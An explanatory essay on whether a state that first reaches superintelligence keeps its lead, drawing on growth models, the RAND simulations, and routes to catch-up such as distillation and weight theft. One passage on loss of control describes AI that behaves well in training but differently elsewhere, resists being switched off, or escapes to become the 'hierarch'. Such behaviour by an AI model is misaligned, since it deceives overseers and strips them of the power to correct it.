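# Rival states after superintelligence: whether the first state's lead lasts, and what catch-up means for war

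## The question: what happens after one state gets there first

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It does not exist yet, but companies in the United States and China are working towards it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among them. One state may well get there before its rivals. Its lead might then last, or its rivals might build superintelligence a year or two later. Which happens changes what each side stands to gain or lose by going to war. Most of the writing on the subject is about the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to any two rival states.

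Superintelligence would probably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI could do it and build better AI, which could do the research better still. Researchers call the rapid progress that might result an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good, a statistician, described such a loop in 1965, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might let one actor dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the loop could include hardware, since AI could help improve chips and produce more of them. They think the loop's early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

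In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most that a winner could gain from reaching superintelligence first a *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". According to Bostrom, a project gains this advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next project, and faster progress widens the gap. He observed that leading projects in the past had been a few months to a few years ahead of those behind them.

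Later writers have tightened the definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other governments, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead requires that the leader be able, acting alone, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and that it be politically plausible that the leader would do so. Bostrom had treated ability and willingness separately. When the two are combined, a weapon that a democracy would never use gives it no decisive advantage, however destructive the weapon is. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponent. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the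 same reasoning, a rival that already has AGI would be much harder to dominate than one that has none.

### "Then what?"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* (2024), an essay widely read in technology and government, assumed that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Gwern Branwen's *'Winning' AI Arms Races* (2024) challenged people who argue for racing on these grounds. Suppose the United States reaches AGI one or at most two years before China. China now knows that AGI is possible and is learning more about how to build it. It can borrow, steal or imitate the first AGI, and it has every reason to hurry. "Then what?" Branwen asks. If the leading state spends that time enjoying fast economic growth, its rival will have AGI too by the end of it. A leader that means to do something else has to say what, and why a real government would go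 through with it.

Branwen uses the atomic bomb as a precedent. By building it, the United States made sure that the Soviet Union would want one, and it had no plan that it was willing to carry out before the Soviets built theirs. He also anticipates the reply that the AGIs will think of something. He argues that better advice does not help if the leading state's government refuses to carry out the only workable plans.

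The challenge is strong, but it assumes that the follower is a year or two from reaching the same point, which for Branwen is AGI. If an intelligence explosion happened in that time, the leader could be well past AGI when its rival got there, with options it did not have at the start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Progress may be too continuous for any single step in capability to provide one, and slow progress in robotics may hold back the manufacture of the weapons it would require.

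Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line, because China could still build powerful AI after the United States had done so. China would not have to overtake the United States to threaten it. Adler's example is an AI that can disrupt American nuclear command and control a small percentage of the time, which would be a serious problem for the United States even if its own AI could do the same to China far more reliably. "Catch-up" can therefore mean either closing the gap with the leader or merely becoming able to threaten it. An article in the security magazine Lawfare also rejects the image of a finish line, and adds that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer what the leader has learned.

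Governments would want to know early whether the first state's lead would last. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which participants debated what it would mean for a Chinese company to reach AGI before an American one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage, meaning a benefit from being first that continues after a rival also reaches AGI.

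### How late, and how far behind

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to "lead in AI": on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. The last two are easy to confuse. The *capability gap* is how much stronger the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. The *time lag* is how many months the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. One can grow while the other stays the same.

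In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes a follower's lag in time from its gap in capability. His illustrative scenario follows a leader from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Because better AI speeds up the research, the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. A follower on the same path, always three months behind, is just setting out in month three, when Gan's formula puts the leader about 4 percent of the way along. In month 18 the leader has arrived and the follower is only halfway, so the gap has grown roughly twelvefold even though the lag is still three months. These figures are assumed, and the gap would grow less if progress accelerated more slowly. If progress flattened out near some ceiling, the same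 three-month lag would eventually leave only a very small gap in capability.

This resolves much of the disagreement about how much a small lead is worth. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, since those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Someone who replies that the rival is only months behind does not contradict him, because how much those months matter depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

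Gan also distinguishes the lag from the number of months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The two can differ because a follower that has relied on the leader's ideas slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

### Three possible futures

In one possible future, the follower catches up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this usually happens with new technology, in a reply that Grace published alongside her summary of Bostrom. He wrote that a small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its lead is large enough to make up for its size. The argument is weaker for a large state than for a company, because a large state already does a good part of the world's research. If the follower does catch up, the leader's advantage is temporary, and the leader may feel pressed to use it while it lasts. Once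 both states have superintelligence, they would fight any war as equals.

A limited gap might persist instead. The follower keeps improving and picks up much of what the leader discovers, but never catches up. Some growth models settle into such a balance. Peace then depends on whether the follower can still do the leader enough harm to deter an attack. The two governments may judge this differently. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to do well.

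The gap might instead grow without end. Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning of those who expect this, a camp they call the dominance doctrine. Once AI does the research that improves AI, the speed of progress depends on how good the best available AI is at that research, so the actor with the best AI pulls away from everyone else at an increasing rate. Even a small lead at the crucial moment then becomes impossible to make up. A follower that expects this knows its chances in a war will never be better than they are now. A leader that gets through the early period may later be able to impose its terms without fighting.

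Even if the gap keeps growing forever, the follower may well reach superintelligence too, at a level the leader passed long before. If that level is enough to protect its nuclear forces or to damage the leader badly, the follower could be reasonably safe while falling further behind every year. Adler's point about thresholds applies here as much as it does to a close contest. These futures could also happen in sequence, with the gap widening during an intelligence explosion and narrowing once the leader runs into physical limits.

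### What the question takes for granted

All of this supposes that someone can build superintelligence. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of AI companies think it could be three to five years away, but cautions that it "is not a given". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of those surveyed thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Expected dates have moved earlier quickly since the survey, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought,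 the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state prevail over all the others. If they are right, a lead in AI will matter about as much as leads in other important technologies have.

A second assumption is that the state where superintelligence first appears will control it. At present, private companies do most of the building. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, and they do not always do what the government wants. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model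 was supporting American military operations in Iran. Grace argues that the copies of an AI could together be worth more than the work of all humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, if many different parties were running them for their own purposes. A company that sells its AI worldwide creates something close to that situation.

States might not remain the main actors, either. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Segal thinks that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A government with reason to fear a coup by its own leading laboratory would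 have to worry about more than its lead over a foreign rival. For now, though, governments command the armies and the nuclear weapons, so it makes sense to begin with them.

The gravest doubt is whether people would control a superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may lose the race, that the race may set off a war, and that humanity may lose control of AI. Only the last danger is new. They explain that developers reward an AI for what it does but often cannot tell why it does it, so an AI that behaves well in training may behave quite differently elsewhere. Even an AI that was not hostile could be dangerous, because its goals might use up resources that people need, and almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might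 itself become the hierarch", and it would then hardly matter which state had been ahead. Racing raises the risk because it takes time and money away from safety research. Bauschard questions why those who expect AI to bring dominance assume that the state which built it would still be in charge if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. The likelihood of losing control is disputed. Some philosophers expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI would arrive at good values by itself, though others disagree, and a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

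## How a lead grows or closes: the growth models

Suppose a government does keep control of its AI and is six months ahead of its rival. How much that lead matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the recent pace by placing 179 models on a single capability scale built from scores on 38 tests. They concluded that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year because developers keep finding more efficient methods.

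If two states have the same number of chips and both improve at this rate, sixfold a year, a state six months behind needs √6, or about 2.4, times as much computing as the leader to match it. A rich state could build that. If AI takes over the research in both states and progress runs ten times faster, six months contain five years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower needs 6⁵, or about 7,800, times as much computing. No state could build that much, although the follower is still only six months behind. At four times the old pace, the follower would need 36 times as much.

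These factors measure efficiency, and they overstate the difference in what the two AIs can do, because capability rises only with the logarithm of computing. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a 7,800-fold advantage in efficiency comes to about 1.5 units, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. So the leader in the fast case would be nearly one and a half times as far ahead of its rival as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4. At the present pace, the same lag would equal about a seventh of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. If the relation still held at such high scores, the leader's AI in the fast case could handle tasks about 250 times as long as the follower's.

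Both the rate and the speed-up are uncertain. The sixfold estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which give about 4, 5 and 20 times a year. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If progress is ten times faster, the six-month gap is about 1,000-fold at a yearly rate of 4 and more than 3 million-fold at a yearly rate of 20.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Because that acceleration came from a new kind of model, it does not show how much faster AI research goes once AIs do it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question directly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company, but much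 of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A rival government trying to estimate how far behind it was would have less evidence than METR had.

### When progress reaches a ceiling

The same lag gives the leader very little advantage once there is nothing left to discover. Suppose progress runs at ten times the old pace until the leader reaches the most efficient AI physically possible. On that day the follower's AI is about 7,800 times less efficient. Three months later the gap is about 88 times, and three months after that the follower reaches the same limit and the gap is gone. Tom Davidson expects something similar for whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow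 the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that had pulled far ahead would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others would then catch up, unless it had used its lead to take resources it could keep, such as those in space.

With a ceiling like this one, the gap is widest when the leader reaches the ceiling, and then it starts to close. A leader that saw the ceiling coming would know that its overwhelming advantage would last for only one more lag. It might still keep some advantage afterwards if it had more hardware. With equally good software but five times as many chips and robots as its rival, it would have five times as much AI labour, a gap the follower could narrow by building more of its own.

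A leader could also set its own ceiling. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on the capability of their models, and commit not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. He suggested setting the limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that he was eager to work on shared measures, but that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. For example, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. If the leader stopped at such a limit and its rival kept working, the rival would catch up after a period equal to its lag, as it would at a physical ceiling.

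### Gradual progress and secret ideas

Bostrom described one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage by leaping ahead in an intelligence explosion. Many critics expect progress more like that of the Industrial Revolution, steady and spread over many competitors, though Christiano thought it would go 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the critics' view for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

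He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and everything now moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

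To keep its lead, the project has to keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo thought this possible because research would speed up while leaks and spying would still happen at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. The project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors already support AI companies through years of losses. Nor, he argued, would it need to out-research the rest of the world, because it could use everything others publish as well as its own secrets, and so would have more to work with than any single rival.

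The leader's rivals might pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo argued that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. This argument is much weaker once AIs do the research. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might dominate.

A few months later he found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world's researchers publish ten important ideas a year and the leader has thirty that its rival lacks. The leader is then three years ahead. If the pace rises to a hundred ideas a year and the leader still has thirty secrets, its rival can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would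 need three hundred secrets. Three-year leads may be common today, but at today's pace they amount to a tenth of the ideas his argument needed.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that drive onto a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This matches the opening example, in which each state does all its own research. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars, representing published research, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a great deal. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas came from public sources, keeping a three-year lead throughout would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

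The correction weakens the case for states less than the case for companies. Whether a leader can pull ahead depends heavily on its share of the world's progress, and Kokotajlo suggests in his review that having 30 percent of the relevant research in one place, at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably be enough. The United States or China could reach that share more easily than any single company could. Christiano himself, whom Kokotajlo quotes, thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually be able to win a war handily. Followers may also benefit less from the leaders' progress if leading laboratories hold back whatever would help their competitors, as Anthropic did with METR.

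### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also come to dominate by growing, without attacking anyone. In ordinary times this does not work. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same rate it will always be eight times the size. In the article on outgrowing the world, Davidson argues that AGI could change this, once it can do physical work as well as cognitive work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up by much. To show what would follow if it did, he uses this equation:

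Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is time, and the growth rate at any moment is k times the current size. If k is 0.01 and t is in years, two economies of sizes 2 and 1 start out growing at 2 percent and 1 percent a year. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger is six times as big. After 49 years they are 100 and just under 2, and the ratio is about 51. In year 50 the formula makes the larger economy infinite, which is impossible, so something would have to slow its growth before then.

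The follower's lag, however, never changes. The smaller economy reaches size 2, where the larger one started, in year 50. It reaches 10 in year 90 and 100 in year 99, always fifty years after the leader. In this equation, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap becomes enormous even though nothing holds the follower back. If nobody interfered, the follower would reach every level the leader had passed, but it might not have fifty years in which to do so.

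Davidson then considers several objections. One is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is really a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the technology at once and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. With starting sizes of 1 and 3 and the same k, the American share falls below 5 percent within 30 years. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and that China might if it led instead. The United States and its allies are already above half.

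No country is self-sufficient, either. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and a state that cut itself off would have to recreate steps it has never performed. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could threaten a break to get favourable terms, or withdraw gradually. This works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up level. Davidson points out that a temporary setback matters little when economies double every few weeks. An early setback does much more harm. In the example above, cutting both economies to a third delays the larger one's explosive growth from year 50 to year 150.

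Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson's best answers are that a common ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away. But given the objection about trade, the leader will probably need allies, and they would have reason to worry about being left behind next.

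He has most trouble with the objection that followers can copy the leader's discoveries. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort.

### The RAND model

Davidson's equation has no copying in it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND in which copying and compounding work against each other. By a decisive economic advantage he means a state of competition in which feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower can no longer restore balance. The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they deploy AI (Δz) and in hardware (Δh). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the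 two are equal, and 1 means that the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. The gaps change as follows:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The first term in each line (φ, ξ or ψ) is a head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The λ terms describe how a gap changes on its own. When λ is negative, the gap closes, as when the follower copies the leader. A λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. When λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

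The other terms link the gaps to one another. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), and Δy is the gap in income. The term τ holds deployment back when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, which in the model means its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware.

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink back towards zero or grow without end. Suppose first that technology does tend to spread, so that λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow when

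βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If hardware is scarce, the gaps grow when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this loop, income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. If λx is positive, the gaps grow in both situations for every combination of values Sytsma tried.

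He illustrates the possibilities with named cases. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade fast and the loops are weak. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. In the "development flywheel", advantages fade almost as fast as at the scaling wall, but the links between use and improvement are very strong. His parameter values give these results:

| Case | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
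|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: gaps close | 0.0005 < 0.06: gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: gaps grow | 0.01 < 0.015: gaps close |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: gaps grow | 0.09 > 0.02: gaps grow |

The "stable gap" closes while hardware is scarce, but it halves only about every 32 years, so it looks permanent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. If hardware became plentiful, the same parameter values would make the gap grow. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, because it keeps the leader from using as much AI as it would like. With the flywheel's stronger feedback loops, a shortage only slows the leader down, since it can spend its extra income on the hardware it lacks.

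The flywheel case also shows that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, even when the follower copies quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match the best American models. In a summary of the report, Sytsma concludes from this that efficient methods can close the gap between two countries' models without narrowing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

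### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain ones at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. For two economies that start out equal, this means the leader grows about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. In the remaining runs, the gaps grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but had almost no effect on whether the gaps closed.

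Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) involved an intelligence explosion. Another 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware. Only 2 did so through the flywheel alone, because a leader that expands its use of AI that fast soon runs short of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three years.

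Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still stop the process late. He changed the parameters in each of these runs from the moment the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI in other countries. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

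| Policy | Explosion? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Late denial usually worked if the policy was strong and there was no explosion, but it rarely worked if there was an explosion. When it failed against an explosion, even a strong policy delayed catch-up by only about 1.3 years. Starting strong denial early helped, preventing about a quarter of the explosion cases.

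The results without an explosion are tentative because they come from only about 80 runs. The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx, which can be as high as 0.50, by only 0.06. It is unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. Full-stack denial looks much like the chip export controls that the United States, the likelier leader, already applies to China. A follower could do the same only if it controlled something that the leader needed and could not replace.

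### What the results rest on

About half of the simulations end in overwhelming dominance, but that share is not an estimate of its probability, because it depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, the technology gap widened itself from the start, and those runs could not converge. In the other 1,500 or so, technology tends to spread. More than half of these converged, and only about one in eighteen reached a hundredfold gap. These are the relevant runs for someone who is confident that there will be no intelligence explosion, and they are fairly reassuring for the follower.

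Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast (an increase of three times the original rate), that half of software progress counts towards the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying by the follower. Multiplying these (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4) gives 0.53, which he rounded down. The quarter is his own assumption, and it is close to the point in dispute. If only a twentieth of the speed-up survived copying, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and about a quarter of the runs would have a self-widening gap instead of five-eighths.

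Another problem is that the calculation of λx gives the amount the gap would grow each year, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that, the gap in the model grows faster than the calculation supports, and the difference becomes large well before the leader is a hundred times richer.

The gaps also grow endlessly because, as a simplification, the model keeps each λ the same however far apart the two economies are. In a footnote, Sytsma considers what would happen if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, which is plausible, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. The gap would then grow very large and stop. Suppose the technology gap's tendency to widen is 0.1 when the two economies are level, and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the gap. The widening stops at a gap of 2, with the leader about 7.4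 times ahead. The first few years would look much like the start of an endless divergence, but a follower would have much less to fear. A technology ceiling, which the model also lacks, would eventually stop the widening too.

Other assumptions bear more directly on rivalry between states. In the model, AI can do all human work, and nobody ever loses control of it. There are no third countries, so a follower cannot find allies and a coalition cannot outweigh the leader, although coalitions were central to Davidson's argument. Sytsma says explicitly that he is modelling income and that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce anyone. The model also leaves out war. A follower that has fallen to a fifth of the leader's income can only adjust its economic policies or do nothing, and in most of the runs with an explosion it ends up a hundred times poorer either way. A real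 government that saw this coming could also use its army.

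## How a follower catches up: copying, theft and its own research

The RAND model represents everything a follower learns from the leader with one parameter, and Sytsma had to guess part of its value. A real follower can learn in several ways. Some require almost no resources, others require spies or factories, and the leader can block some far more easily than others.

### Ideas and published methods

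The easiest thing for a follower to learn is that an approach works. A laboratory that knows a rival has succeeded can put its money into the same approach and drop the alternatives. In his Forethought article on outgrowing the world, Davidson gives the example of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in 2024. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing used for each answer. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. China's DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model to score as well.

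To close this route, a leader would have to hide what its AI can do, which is hard for a company with products to sell. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves showing how far their models' pretraining loss had fallen over the years. Laboratories had long treated such curves as some of their most sensitive secrets, according to a Chinese news report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival can learn from the curves how much improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it.

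A follower gains more from knowing the leader's methods. Davidson writes that DeepSeek copied American companies' training techniques and improved on them. A leader can stop publishing its methods, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings were a step in that direction, but researchers take what they know to their next job. *Against racing to AGI* notes that researchers still move between leading laboratories and between countries, and treats this as a sign that no real race has begun. A government could restrict those moves, but that would probably slow its own companies too, since they also learn by hiring one another's researchers.

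### Outputs and weights

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through *distillation*, in which it puts many questions to that model and trains its own on the answers. The follower gains many of the model's skills without doing the research behind them. But it needs a good model to start from, and it can copy only what the leader sells. The leader can limit copying by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its best model for itself. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

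A follower that steals a model's weights, the stored numbers that make it up, gets the whole model without paying to train it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such theft could keep any leader from getting very far ahead. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that the thief must be skilled enough to run the model and improve it. AI might also make the companies' defences much better, though nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

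Stolen weights give the follower the leader's model as of the day of the theft, but not the training data or methods, and the leader keeps working. If AI is improving slowly, one theft could nearly close the gap for a year. In an intelligence explosion, the stolen model would be out of date within weeks. The follower could use it for AI research, but with fewer chips it would run fewer copies and fall behind again. Theft reliably prevents a large lead only if the follower can repeat it or has about as much computing power as the leader.

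### Chips, robots and factories

Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop a rival from getting any chips, phones or robots to take apart. The rival could probably learn a good deal about building robots by taking one apart. It could learn the layout of an advanced chip the same way, but manufacturing the chip takes machines and production skills that it could not learn from the finished product. Even the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines.

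Production abroad would give away more. An American company with superintelligence would have almost unlimited cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories and workers would still be in other countries. Davidson expects the company to sell its AI's services there. In Germany, for example, the AI would tell workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit, though the German manufacturers might keep most of it if several AI companies competed. Either way, the robots and factories would be in Germany.

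The leader could write restrictions into its licences, and Davidson suggests that American companies might instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy anything. Its government could also ban foreign sales, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue and their customers might turn to Chinese AI. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to accept such losses, unless a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government. The United States would be unlikely to license its best technology to China, so foreign production would help China only indirectly. But China would find it much easier to learn about machines running in dozens of countries than about machines that never left the United States.

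### The follower's own research

A leader cannot stop its rival's own research by keeping secrets. How far that research gets depends partly on how much AI progress comes from better algorithms, which a clever team can find or copy, and how much comes from computing power, which takes chips and electricity. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms have dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing and data.

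Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year. Suppose a follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does, but can put only half as much computing into each model. At that rate, it reaches each of the leader's levels once efficiency has doubled, which takes between four and five months. With a tenth of the computing, it needs about 15 months. So a follower that is good at finding or copying algorithms can make up for a large shortage of chips by waiting a little.

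This is too generous to the follower if new methods work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold in one of 10²⁵. A follower limited to small training runs could gain almost nothing from knowing about the method. The effect matters less for China, whose leading companies already train large models, than for a poorer state.

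Researchers also need chips to find new algorithms, because they find them by running experiments. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can copy an algorithm with little computing, but it needs a lot to discover the next one.

### Would secrecy improve?

Kokotajlo disputed Davidson's view that technology will spread widely by default. He argued that copying products, like leaking secrets, happens at human speed. If China were progressing 100 times faster than normal, American engineers who bought a new Chinese product would still need months to take it apart, work out how it was made and adapt their own factories, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become much rarer. A whole industry of people now know things worth stealing, but once AIs do the research, almost no human will know the important secrets, and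 human spies will not be able to join the research teams. A state deeper into the intelligence explosion would also be better at keeping hackers out.

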